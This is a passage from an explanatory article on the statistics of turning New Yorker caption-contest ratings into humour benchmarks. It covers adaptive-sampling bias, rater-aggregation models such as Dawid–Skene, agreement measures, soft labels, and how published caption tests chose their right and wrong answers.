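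Later contests switched to KL-LUCB. Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos developed a version with the contest in mind in *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (2017). The algorithm computes a lower as well as an upper bound for each caption. At every step, it collects one rating for the caption with the highest mean and another for the remaining caption with the highest upper bound. It stops when the leading caption's lower bound is above every other caption's upper bound.

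The new method also takes advantage of the low ratings most captions receive. On a scale from 0 to 1, with "somewhat funny" at ½, the average caption scores about 0.11. With a mean that low, most ratings must be zeros, so they cannot vary much. Their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is at most 0.096, while the older bounds use the largest variance possible on this scale, 0.25. Using the smaller figure lets the algorithm rule out a poor caption with roughly 40% as many ratings.

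Both methods are designed to find the best caption with as few ratings as possible. Mankoff and colleagues prove that theirs identifies it with a probability that the organisers can set in advance. They give no such guarantee for the score of the caption in 3,000th place. A benchmark builder who pairs that caption with another needs one, though a contest doesn't.

### Means that are too high and means that are too low

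Picking the highest of many noisy means favours captions that were lucky, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*. Suppose 1,000 captions are equally funny, each with a true mean of 1.20 and ratings with a standard deviation of 0.49. With 85 ratings per caption, the standard error is 0.053, and the highest observed mean will be about 1.37, even though that caption is no funnier than the others.

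Adaptive sampling reduces the problem for the leading captions by collecting more ratings of them. The standard deviation of a caption's ratings can't exceed 1 on this scale, so with 1,000 ratings the standard error of the mean is at most 0.032. The top-ten mean of 1.824 is probably a few hundredths too high.

The curse is more troublesome when researchers treat observed scores as exact. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) tests search algorithms on data from a contest with 9,061 captions, each rated about 155 times. It takes the observed share of readers who found each caption at least somewhat funny as the ground truth, then simulates new votes from those shares. This is a fair test of the algorithms because the simulated votes follow those shares. But a share based on 155 ratings has a standard error of up to four percentage points, so the caption with the highest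 observed share may not have been the best one in the contest.

Adaptive sampling also creates a bias in the opposite direction. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the average of adaptively collected data tends to be too low for every option, including the best one. Their proof needs two conditions, and lil' UCB meets both. For a given number of observations, a higher average for an option must never make the algorithm less likely to pick it. And when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks.

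Suppose captions A and B each have a true 50% chance of making a reader laugh. One reader sees A and another sees B. A third reader then sees whichever caption did better, or A if they tied. A laugh counts as 1 and no laugh as 0. The first two readers can produce four equally likely results, and for each one the table shows the average outcome after the third reader's vote.

| First reader of A | First reader of B | Third reader sees | A's mean | B's mean | Higher of the two |
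|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| laughs | laughs | A | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| laughs | doesn't | A | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| doesn't | laughs | B | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| doesn't | doesn't | A | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| | | **Average** | **0.44** | **0.44** | **0.69** |

Over many repetitions of the contest, each caption's mean rating averages 0.44, although its true value is 0.50. This downward bias arises because a caption with an unlucky start tends to get no more readers, so its mean stays low, while one with a lucky start tends to get another reader, who pulls its mean back towards 0.50. The higher of the two means still averages 0.69 because of the winner's curse, which concerns whichever caption comes first in each contest rather than a particular caption.

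Three readers are an extreme case. In simulations of lil' UCB with two to five options and an average of four to eight observations per option, Nie and colleagues found biases between −0.26 and −0.35, measured in standard deviations of a single observation. A bias of −0.35 would lower an average caption's mean score by nearly 0.2 points. Captions in the contest's bottom half have about ten times as many ratings as the simulated options, so their bias is probably much smaller, though it may not vanish. In a longer simulation, the best option's bias soon disappeared, but the weaker options' means could stay too low.

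The proof covers methods that pick one option at a time, and KL-LUCB picks two. The bias probably remains, since a caption with low early ratings still gets fewer later ratings to correct its mean. *Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy* (2018) notes that most commonly used bandit algorithms satisfy the two conditions.

Adaptive sampling may also change how readers use the scale. As the algorithm learns, visitors see a larger share of good captions, and Cooper and Yamagishi found in speech experiments that people rate the same item lower when its competitors are better. That would lower the scores of captions that the website shows mostly late in the week. In contests 508 and 509, the organisers asked visitors only about the top 25 captions for the second half of the week. A drop in those captions' ratings at the changeover would be evidence of the effect, although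 the winner's curse alone would cause some drop.

Researchers can avoid the bias by using contests that showed captions without regard to earlier ratings. The NEXT data's maintainers regard such ratings as unbiased. NextML lists contest 540 as entirely non-adaptive, and contests 497 to 519 and 559 as using both adaptive and non-adaptive sampling. In those mixed contests, a researcher could measure the bias directly by comparing the same caption's mean under the two methods. Contest 641, the one with 9,061 captions, may also be non-adaptive. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* describes its captions as chosen at random, which fits how evenly the ratings were spread across captions, but NextML's list implies that an adaptive algorithm chose them.

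Correcting the adaptive ratings is harder. Nie and colleagues tested collecting two ratings each time, one to guide the algorithm and the other to estimate the mean. The second set is unbiased, but using only half the data made the estimates noisier, and overall error under lil' UCB rose by 1% to 12%. A second method, which models how the algorithm made each choice, removed 85% to 95% of lil' UCB's bias, but it requires adding random noise to the algorithm's choices during data collection. Neither method can correct ratings that a contest has already collected.

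### When a gap between two means is large enough

Many training methods need pairs of captions with a known winner, so researchers must decide how far apart two mean scores have to be for one caption to count as better. Zhang and colleagues require a gap of at least three times the captions' combined standard deviation, which they define as the spread of readers' scores. They collected 1,000 such pairs per contest.

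Taken literally, the rule would leave almost no pairs to train on. A caption with the typical top-ten mean of 1.824 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.38, so the rule would require a gap of at least 1.14. Even if every reader rated the other caption unfunny, the gap would be only 0.82. A typical top-ten caption therefore could not form a valid pair with any other entry, and a contest could not yield 1,000 pairs.

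The rule makes sense if it refers to standard errors:

*m*_A − *m*_B ≥ 3 × √( SE_A² + SE_B² ).

*Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis on training a model to write captions, uses this version with a multiplier of 1.5, and Lange says it follows Zhang and colleagues almost directly. Zhang and colleagues probably meant standard errors, given the arithmetic and this one later reader's interpretation.

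On this reading, the gap a pair needs depends heavily on how many ratings the captions received. Two captions with 85 ratings each and a standard deviation of 0.5 need a gap of 0.23. Two captions with 821 ratings each need a gap of only 0.12, even if their standard deviation is 0.8. The rule therefore accepts small differences between popular captions while rejecting larger ones between captions the algorithm dropped early. The mild and divisive captions would never form a pair because their means are identical.

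Lange lowered the multiplier to get more training pairs. If two captions were equally funny, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three combined standard errors, in either direction, about 0.3% of the time, and a gap of at least 1.5 about 13% of the time. Lange's actual error rate should be well below 13%, because the thesis drops captions with fewer than 50 votes and draws the two captions in a pair from different parts of the ranking, such as the top 5% and the bottom 20%, so most pairs differ by far more than the minimum.

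### Alternatives to the plain mean

*Shrinkage* moves every caption's mean towards the overall mean, and moves it furthest when there are few ratings:

shrunken mean = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × overall mean, with *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*).

Here *k* is the variance of ratings within one caption divided by the variance of true means across captions. Lange's training set allows a rough estimate. The mean scores of its 874,357 captions have a standard deviation of 0.126, so their variance is 0.0159. If a typical caption's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, sampling noise at 85 ratings accounts for 0.0029 of that variance. The remaining 0.0130 reflects real differences between captions, so *k* is about 0.25 / 0.0130, or 19. Using this *k* has the same effect as giving every caption 19 extra ratings at the overall mean.

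Suppose one caption has a mean of 1.60 from 20 ratings and another has a mean of 1.55 from 821. Shrinkage lowers the first to 1.41 and the second only to 1.54, which reverses their order. If the assumed spread of true means is right, the shrunken estimates need no further correction for adaptive sampling, because the algorithm chooses captions using only ratings that are already in the calculation.

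The weak point of simple shrinkage is the spread it assumes. If the captions' scores followed a bell curve with Lange's standard deviation, the top ten of 6,044 would average about 1.62. They average 1.824, so there are more outstanding captions than a bell curve predicts, and simple shrinkage would underrate one that had only a few ratings.

Shrinkage can also penalise a caption for dividing its readers if a researcher estimates *k* from each caption's own variance, which is a reasonable choice. At 85 ratings, the mild caption then scores 1.73 and the divisive one 1.53. At 821 ratings, they score 1.79 and 1.75. With a single value of *k*, the two captions stay tied whenever they have the same number of ratings.

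The *median*, the middle rating when all are sorted, is a common choice when a few extreme values distort the mean. It works poorly here because raters have only three possible answers. Any caption with a mean below 1.5 has a median of 1, so nearly all of a contest's 6,044 captions would tie for last place.

Counting the *share of readers who choose the top category* avoids deciding how far apart the categories are. By this measure, the divisive caption wins by 40% to 0%. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* instead uses the share who choose at least "somewhat funny", which puts the mild caption ahead by 80% to 40%. The Pudding reports that 27% of readers found one caption funny, a figure that is easy to understand once one knows whether "somewhat funny" counts. The top-category share is unreliable for weaker captions, though. If 3% of readers find a caption funny, 85 ratings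 will include two or three such votes on average, and one vote more or fewer changes the score by a third or more.

An *ordinal model* such as the ordered probit estimates the reactions behind the answers instead of assigning numbers to the categories. It is hard to fit to the two example captions because each has a category that nobody chose. We can fix this without altering the means by changing the mild caption's ratings to 22% unfunny, 76% somewhat funny and 2% funny, and the divisive one's to 58% unfunny, 4% somewhat funny and 38% funny. With the thresholds between categories still at −1 and 1, the model estimates an average reaction of −0.5 for the mild caption and −4.9 for the divisive one.

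The mild caption now wins easily, whereas a divisive caption won in the earlier ordered-probit example. A bell curve is symmetrical, so when 58% of readers fall below the lower threshold, the average must fall below it too. To fit so few "somewhat funny" answers between the thresholds, the curve must also have a standard deviation of about 19, nearly ten times the distance between them. This suggests that the bell curve is the wrong shape. The ratings look more like those of two groups of readers, one of which got the joke.

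## Combining raters who disagree

A plain mean weights every rating equally, whoever gave it. This does little harm when a caption has hundreds of ratings, but most benchmarks have far fewer per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) gives the usual number as one to five raters per item, which is few enough for one careless rater to change a label.

### When a majority vote works

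The commonest rule is to record whichever answer most raters gave. Its mathematical defence is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an item has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each of *n* raters picks the correct one with probability *p*. If *n* is odd and the raters err independently, the majority is correct with probability

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

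| Accuracy of each rater | 3 raters | 9 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 35% | 27% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 73% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Extra raters help only if each does better than chance. If most people would get a question wrong, a larger crowd is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

Independent errors are harder to find. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, vote on whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Across 1,000 pairs, the individual models were right 64% to 72% of the time. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

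Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. More judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1 / 0.391, about 2.6. Even unanimity was weaker evidence than it looked. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong, when independent errors would have produced almost none.

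Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, since the answer key also comes from a vote. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. People's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli roughly estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time say that caption A is funnier, and one who is right 90% of the time says B. If the raters err independently and neither caption was the favourite beforehand, the votes are this likely under each answer:

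A is funnier: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036

B is funnier: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144

The probability of B is 0.144 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.8, so the weighted label differs from the majority vote. Each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen option by *p* / (1 − *p*), which is 9 for the stronger rater and 1.5 for each weaker one. Six weaker raters would have to agree to outvote the stronger one.

This calculation needs the raters' accuracies, and nobody has an answer key to compute them from. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the problem for patient records, where several observers may record conflicting answers and the true one is unknown. The information comes from how often raters agree. Take questions with two equally common answers, and raters who err independently and equally often in both directions. The rate *a*₁₂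 at which raters 1 and 2 agree then satisfies

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

In the example, the two weaker raters would agree with each other on 52% of items, and each would agree with the stronger rater on 58%. That gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. For the stronger rater,

(2*p*₃ − 1)² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64,

so *p*₃ = 0.9, recovered without a single known answer.

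The full Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a *confusion matrix* instead of one accuracy. Its entry π*ᵣ*[*c*, *o*] is the probability that rater *r* answers *o* when the truth is *c*. This matters when raters differ in strictness. Suppose half of all captions are funny. A strict rater says "funny" for 50% of the funny captions and 2% of the rest, while a lenient rater says it for 98% of the funny captions and 50% of the rest. Both are right 74% of the time, but a "funny" from the strict rater multiplies the odds that the caption is funny by 25, while one from the lenient rater roughly doubles them.

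The estimation alternates between labels and raters:

1. Start with the majority label for each item.
2. Treat those labels as correct and count how often each rater gives each answer to items with each label. The counts fill in the confusion matrices, and the share of items with label *c* becomes μ*_c*.
3. Use the matrices to recompute the probability of each label for each item: P(*c*) is proportional to μ*_c* × π₁[*c*, *y*₁] × π₂[*c*, *y*₂] × …, where *yᵣ* is rater *r*'s answer.
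4. Return to step 2, now counting an item that is 80% likely to be B as 0.8 of a B, and stop when the numbers settle.

Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure". It needs raters who have each labelled a fair number of items. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus* that models of this family can struggle without such raters. The caption contest's archive is a poor fit because it records a returning visitor as several people.

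### Guessers and hard items

Some raters click without reading. MACE, a 2013 model for finding out which paid crowd workers are reliable, treats every answer as either knowledge or a guess:

P(answer *o* when the truth is *c*) = θ × (1 if *o* = *c*, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × ξ(*o*).

Here θ is the share of items on which the rater knows the answer, and ξ(*o*) is how often the rater picks *o* when guessing. A rater who always clicks the left-hand caption gets a θ near zero, so their votes hardly count. With three possible answers, MACE estimates three numbers per rater, compared with six for a confusion matrix.

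Other disagreements come from the item. As *Deep learning from crowds* recounts, Whitehill and colleagues extended Dawid and Skene's approach in 2009 to allow for difficulty. Their model, GLAD, sets the chance of a correct answer at

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)),

where α is the rater's ability and β is a positive number that is larger for easier items. A rater with an α of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1, so a mistake on a hard item does little damage to the rater's estimated ability. Because β is always positive, though, difficulty can only pull a good rater down towards 50%. GLAD has no way to represent a trick question that most good raters get wrong.

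### What weighting changes in practice

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) keeps the probabilities from a Dawid–Skene model instead of picking the most likely label. Each answer's score is its expected credit, Σ P(*c*) × *v*(*c*), where *v* is 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. An answer with probabilities of 0.2 for incorrect, 0.3 for partly correct and 0.5 for correct scores 0.65, whereas picking the most likely label would give it a 1.

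One study compared majority vote, ordinary Dawid–Skene and expected credit on judgements of six chatbots by 65 annotators, who were unanimous on only 16.6% of the responses. When the chatbots were ranked repeatedly using random subsets of the annotators, a chatbot's rank typically varied by 0.259 places under majority vote, 0.223 under Dawid–Skene and 0.197 under expected credit. With every annotator included, all three methods put the chatbots in the same order. The scores changed more than the ranks, with one chatbot's score rising from 0.478 to 0.622.

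The benefit did not carry over to the other datasets. On two of them, every method gave perfectly stable rankings, as expected with only two systems to rank. On a third, with two annotators and 39 responses, expected credit was the least stable method. In Bonagiri and colleagues' simulations, it also estimated systems' scores less accurately than majority vote with three labels per item, but more accurately with five. Weighting therefore looks most useful when raters differ a lot and each item has at least five raters, conditions that many benchmarks can't meet.

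### When most raters share a bias

Return to the three caption raters, and suppose the two weaker ones both favour long captions. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they now agree with each other on 90% of items instead of 52%. Each still agrees with the stronger rater on 58%. The equations from before now give

weaker raters: (2*p* − 1)² = (0.80 × 0.16) / 0.16 = 0.80, so *p* ≈ 0.95

stronger rater: (2*p* − 1)² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.80 = 0.032, so *p* ≈ 0.59

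The model wrongly estimates that the biased pair are highly accurate and that the careful dissenter is close to chance. When the pair says A and the dissenter says B, the model assigns B a probability of 0.4%. The true probability is 85%, because two raters with the same bias provide little more evidence than one.

More votes from these three people would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Checking the model's fit wouldn't help either, because two excellent raters and one poor one would produce exactly the same pattern of votes. Items with known answers would expose the bias, but no such items exist for funniness.

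Kohli's language-model judges show a milder version of this. On the 1,000 sentence pairs, Dawid–Skene labels were right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. On another test, which asks which of two explanations is more plausible, Dawid–Skene scored 89.5% and the majority 88.7%. Even weights based on the answer key reached only 72.2% on the sentence pairs. Dropping one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped more, adding 1.3 points.

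### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers often report how far their raters agreed as evidence that the labels are good. The raw percentage is misleading when one answer dominates, so *Cohen's kappa* compares it with chance:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e),

where *p*_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and *p*_e is the share expected if each had handed out the same mix of answers at random. Suppose two people each call 90 of 100 captions unfunny and agree on 84 captions. Chance alone would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, so κ is only 0.11. If each had called half the captions unfunny, the same 84% would give 0.68.

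*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to any number of raters and to items that some raters skipped:

α = 1 − *D*_o / *D*_e.

*D*_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*_e is the average disagreement between ratings taken from anywhere in the data. Researchers can weight disagreements so that "unfunny" against "funny" counts more than "unfunny" against "somewhat funny". Kohli treats a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.667 as only moderate agreement.

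Neither statistic compares the labels with the correct answers. In the earlier medical example, where 980 of 1,000 raters always chose the longer answer, alpha would be about 0.92 even though the labels were right half the time. Kohli's nine judges had similar alphas on two tasks, but their accuracy differed. Alpha was 0.550 on the sentence pairs, where their majority was 72.0% accurate, and 0.577 on the test of explanations, where it was 88.7% accurate. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step about the sentence pairs, their errors became more alike and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

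A label from a large crowd can be stable even when alpha is low, because alpha measures how well one person's answer predicts another's. If every pair of captions splits its raters 60–40, alpha is about 0.04. Yet with 1,000 raters per pair, another 1,000 from the same population would almost certainly choose the same winner.

Xu and Jurgens object that both statistics don't separate ambiguous items from unreliable annotators. They cite research in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, two people with identical opinions would disagree on about a quarter of two-answer questions.

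### Keeping the whole distribution of answers

A majority label makes a 51–49 split look the same as a 99–1 split. A *soft label* instead records the share of raters who gave each answer, and the model has to predict those shares. Teams tested this approach on shared data in the Learning with Disagreements competitions, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that humour was the only subjective task in the first competition. The 2025 edition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference between sentences.

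Scoring a predicted distribution takes more thought than marking an answer right or wrong. In one item from the sarcasm data, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6 and answered 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the soft label is 50% on 1, 25% on 2 and 25% on 3. The table shows the scores for two possible predictions.

| Prediction | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
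|---|---|---|
| 50% on 1, 50% on 4 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 50% on 1, 50% on 6 | 1.0 | 1.75 |

*Manhattan distance* adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares, so it doesn't account for 4 being closer than 6 to what people said. *Wasserstein distance* measures how much of the prediction has to move, and how far, to match the label. Leonardelli and colleagues used Wasserstein distance for the rating scales and Manhattan distance for the categories.

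The earlier competitions had used *cross-entropy*, −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is the actual share, *q* is the predicted share, and lower scores are better. It penalizes overconfidence more than caution. If 70% of people call a reply ironic, predictions of 90% and 50% both miss by 20 points, but the first scores 0.76 and the second scores 0.69. A perfect prediction scores 0.61 rather than zero.

However, cross-entropy has an advantage when there are few raters. Suppose 70% of the population would call a reply ironic, but only five people rated it. On average, a model gets the best cross-entropy by predicting 70%. It gets the best Manhattan distance by predicting 80%, because at least four of the five will say "ironic" slightly more than half the time. The irony data had about five raters per item, so its scores may reward some exaggeration of the majority view.

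Fifteen teams submitted predictions in 2025. The best system's average Manhattan distance on irony was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent distribution. A second task was to predict each individual annotator's answers. The best system was wrong on 28.9% of the irony judgements, a small improvement on the 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. The test included only annotators whose earlier answers the systems had seen, and those answers helped the winning system far more than the annotators' age or gender did.

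### Turning a distribution into a decision

A chatbot asked for the funnier caption has to pick one, and a developer choosing between two models usually wants one score for each. That score can still reflect how raters were split. One simple method gives a model credit equal to the share of raters who chose its answer. If raters split 60–40, the majority answer earns 0.6 and the other earns 0.4. The best strategy is still to pick the majority answer every time, but a model now loses more credit for missing it when the majority is larger.

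Giving each answer credit equal to the share of raters who chose it, instead of scoring against the majority label, can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X misses the majority answer on ten items that split 60–40, model Y misses it on four that split 95–5, and the two models agree on everything else. Majority labels put Y ahead, with four errors to X's ten. Under shared credit, X loses 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2.0 points and Y loses 4 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 3.6, so X is ahead. For a question of taste, the second result is easier to defend, because 40% of raters chose X's answers on the items it missed, compared with 5% for Y's.

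Keeping the full distribution of answers doesn't determine whose answers should be included, and it preserves careless answers along with sincere minority preferences. Xu and Jurgens add that it requires richer annotation and more computing. Publishing each rater's answers is still safer, because anyone can compute majority labels from them later, while the individual answers are lost if only the labels are published.

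### More items or more raters

A fixed budget covers *N* items with *K* raters each. Suppose the budget is 1,000 ratings, each rater is independently right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and two models have true accuracies of 70% and 75%.

| Raters per item | Items | Correct majority labels | Measured gap between models | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80% | 3.0 points | 1.4 |
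| 3 | 333 | 90% | 4.0 points | 1.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 94% | 4.4 points | 1.0 |

With one rater per item, more labels are wrong, which shrinks the measured gap between the models. But for the same number of ratings, using several raters per item leaves fewer items, and the added noise hurts the comparison more. One rater per item is therefore best for telling the models apart, but it is worse for judging how good either model is, because even a perfect model would score only 80% against those labels.

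Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) explored the trade-off in *Forest vs Tree* using simulations fitted to real ratings. One simulated model answered exactly as people do, and the other had 30% noise mixed into its answers. The table gives the smallest budget at which a significance test could distinguish the two models, and the number of raters per item that worked best.

| Data | Comparing majority answers | Comparing whole distributions |
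|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

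Korn and Welty conclude that a fixed number of ratings is better spread over more items when the labels are majority votes, but that capturing the range of opinion takes more raters per item, often over ten. The exact numbers are a poor guide to designing a benchmark because they cover so few items. At 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover about eight comments, and at 240 per item, 250 ratings cover a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because the noisy model is made worse in the same way on every item. Real models fail on some kinds of item and not others, and eight comments would miss most of those failures.

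Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated numerical ratings and also found that the best balance between items and raters depends on how models are scored. When they compared models by average error, 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to people's average rating, adding items helped more than adding raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) used actual ratings to rank systems and found that one rating on each of *n* documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of *n*/2. Its data had only three ratings per item, so its results don't show the effect of using 25.

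These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice the same people rate many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. If the same *K* raters score all *N* items, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²_items / *N* + σ²_raters / *K* + σ²_rest / (*N* × *K*).

Adding items does not reduce the σ²_raters / *K* term. If raters' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average across five raters has an uncertainty of 0.13 points from this term, however many items they score. Having the same people rate both models cancels out differences in strictness, but not a shared liking for one model's style.

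In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this by resampling whole raters instead of separate ratings. On the toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the smallest number of ratings sufficient for comparing majority answers rose from 500 to 2,500. On the chatbot safety data, where 123 people had rated every conversation, the best number of raters for comparing distributions rose from 40 to 100.

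Repeated cartoons cause a similar problem in the caption contest. The captions have plenty of ratings, but they were written for only 365 cartoons. A model that misreads a cartoon may misjudge every pair of its captions, so 1,000 pairs from ten cartoons can provide much less independent evidence than 1,000 pairs spread over all 365.

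## Turning rankings and editors' choices into test questions

To turn a ranking of 6,000 captions into a test, somebody has to pick right and wrong answers. The right answer is usually easy to choose, since it can be a caption from the top of the readers' ranking or one of the editors' finalists. Choosing the wrong answer takes more thought, because that choice determines how hard the question is and what knowledge answering it requires.

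### How Hessel and colleagues built their questions

Hessel and colleagues built three tasks from 704 cartoons published over 14 years of the contest.

In the *Matching* task, a model must choose which of five captions belongs to a cartoon. All five are highly rated, but four come from other contests. Each caption appears once as a right answer and four times as a wrong one, so a model can't raise its score by learning which captions sound good.

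*Quality ranking* gives a model two captions for the same cartoon and asks which is better. The researchers made the pairs in four steps.

1. They took the editors' three finalists as right answers. In the roughly 250 later contests with reader ratings, they also took three of the five captions that readers rated highest, choosing ones that made different jokes.
2. They narrowed down the possible wrong answers. Where readers' ratings existed, they kept only captions from the middle third. For older contests, they trained a language model to predict ratings from a caption's text and dropped the quarter with the lowest predictions.
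3. They thinned out near-duplicates. One cartoon of monsters eating New York drew about 100 versions of "tastes like chicken", which they cut to one.
4. They paired each right answer with a wrong one that had a similar length, amount of punctuation and predicted rating, but made a different joke.

In the *Explanation* task, a model has to say why a caption is funny. One of the researchers wrote 651 explanations for comparison, and crowd workers chose between human and machine versions without being told which was which. They preferred the human version to GPT-4's in 68% of cases.

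For the first two tasks, some models received the cartoon and others received a human-written description of it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on contests that the models had not trained on. The results date from 2022 and 2023.

| | Matching | Crowd favourites | Editors' finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| T5-11B, caption only | 19.4 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
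| T5-11B, caption and description | 70.8 | 62.3 | 65.6 |
| CLIP, caption and image | 62.3 | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-3 with extra training, caption and description | 75.1 | 64.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4, caption and description | 84.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| Three people, caption and image | 94.0 | 83.7 | 64.6 |

The three people, including two of the paper's authors, were much better at picking the crowd's favourites than at picking the editors' finalists. They gave only about 300 ranking answers in total, so each figure could be off by several points, but the 19-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

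The two scores probably differ partly because ordinary people share the crowd's taste rather than the editors', but the wrong answers also differ. A crowd favourite is always paired with a caption that readers placed in the middle third. In older contests, a finalist could be paired with any caption outside the predicted bottom quarter. Even if the predictions had been perfect, 44% of that pool would have come from the third of captions that readers would have liked most, so some of the "wrong" captions may have been as funny as the finalists.

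### The model that never saw the cartoon

T5-11B picked the editors' finalist 64.5% of the time from the captions alone, as often as people who could see the cartoon. Giving the model a description of the cartoon raised its score by only 1.1 points. On the matching task, a description raised its score by 51 points, so the model was able to use the descriptions.

A model that was not shown the cartoon scored about 65% on editors' finalists, so a score at that level is not evidence that a model understands the cartoon. The best model scored 69.8%, only about five points higher. Both captions in a pair were written for the same cartoon, so knowing what is in the picture helps less here than it does in matching.

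The model may have learned something real about humour, since a crisp line is often funnier than a clumsy one whatever the picture. It may also have learned the magazine's house style, because it had trained on finalists from other contests and the three people had not. Or it may have picked up traces of copy-editing, which are unrelated to humour.

The caption-only model did worse on crowd favourites, at 59.4%, probably because of how the researchers matched the pairs. They paired each right answer with a caption that had a similar predicted rating, using a model trained on crowd ratings. This removed some of the differences in wording that appeal to crowds, but not necessarily those that appeal to editors.

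Two test-takers can each get 65% by answering different questions correctly, so equal scores don't mean that the people ignored the cartoon too. The result shows why this kind of benchmark needs a caption-only baseline, since guessing alone gets 50%, which makes every score look better than it is.

### Choosing wrong answers by their rank

Later tests take both answers from the readers' ranking. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) pairs a caption from the top ten with one ranked between 1,000 and 1,009, and adds a harder version in which the captions are closer in rank. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 23 reasoning tasks, keeps the wider gap but adds more wrong answers.

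| Test | Right answer | Wrong answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessel and colleagues, crowd favourites | One of the top five | One from the middle third | 50% |
| *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, standard | Ranks 1–10 | One from ranks 1,000–1,009 | 50% |
| *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, harder | Ranks 30–39 | One from ranks 300–309 | 50% |
| Kazemi and colleagues | One of the top ten | Several from ranks 1,000–1,009 | 10% |

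A caption ranked 1,000th is in the top sixth of a contest with about 6,000 entries and in the top ninth of the contest with 9,061. These tests therefore require a model to tell the best captions from better-than-average ones, which is harder than telling them from typical entries.

A caption can score better than average even when most of its raters found it unfunny. If mean scores followed a bell curve with the spread in Lange's training data, a caption at rank 1,000 would average about 1.34 on the scale from 1 to 3. At least 66% of its raters would then have answered "unfunny". The top ten average 1.824, about 0.48 higher. A caption at rank 1,000 has roughly 100 ratings and a standard error of at most 0.08, so there is little doubt that readers preferred the top-ten caption.

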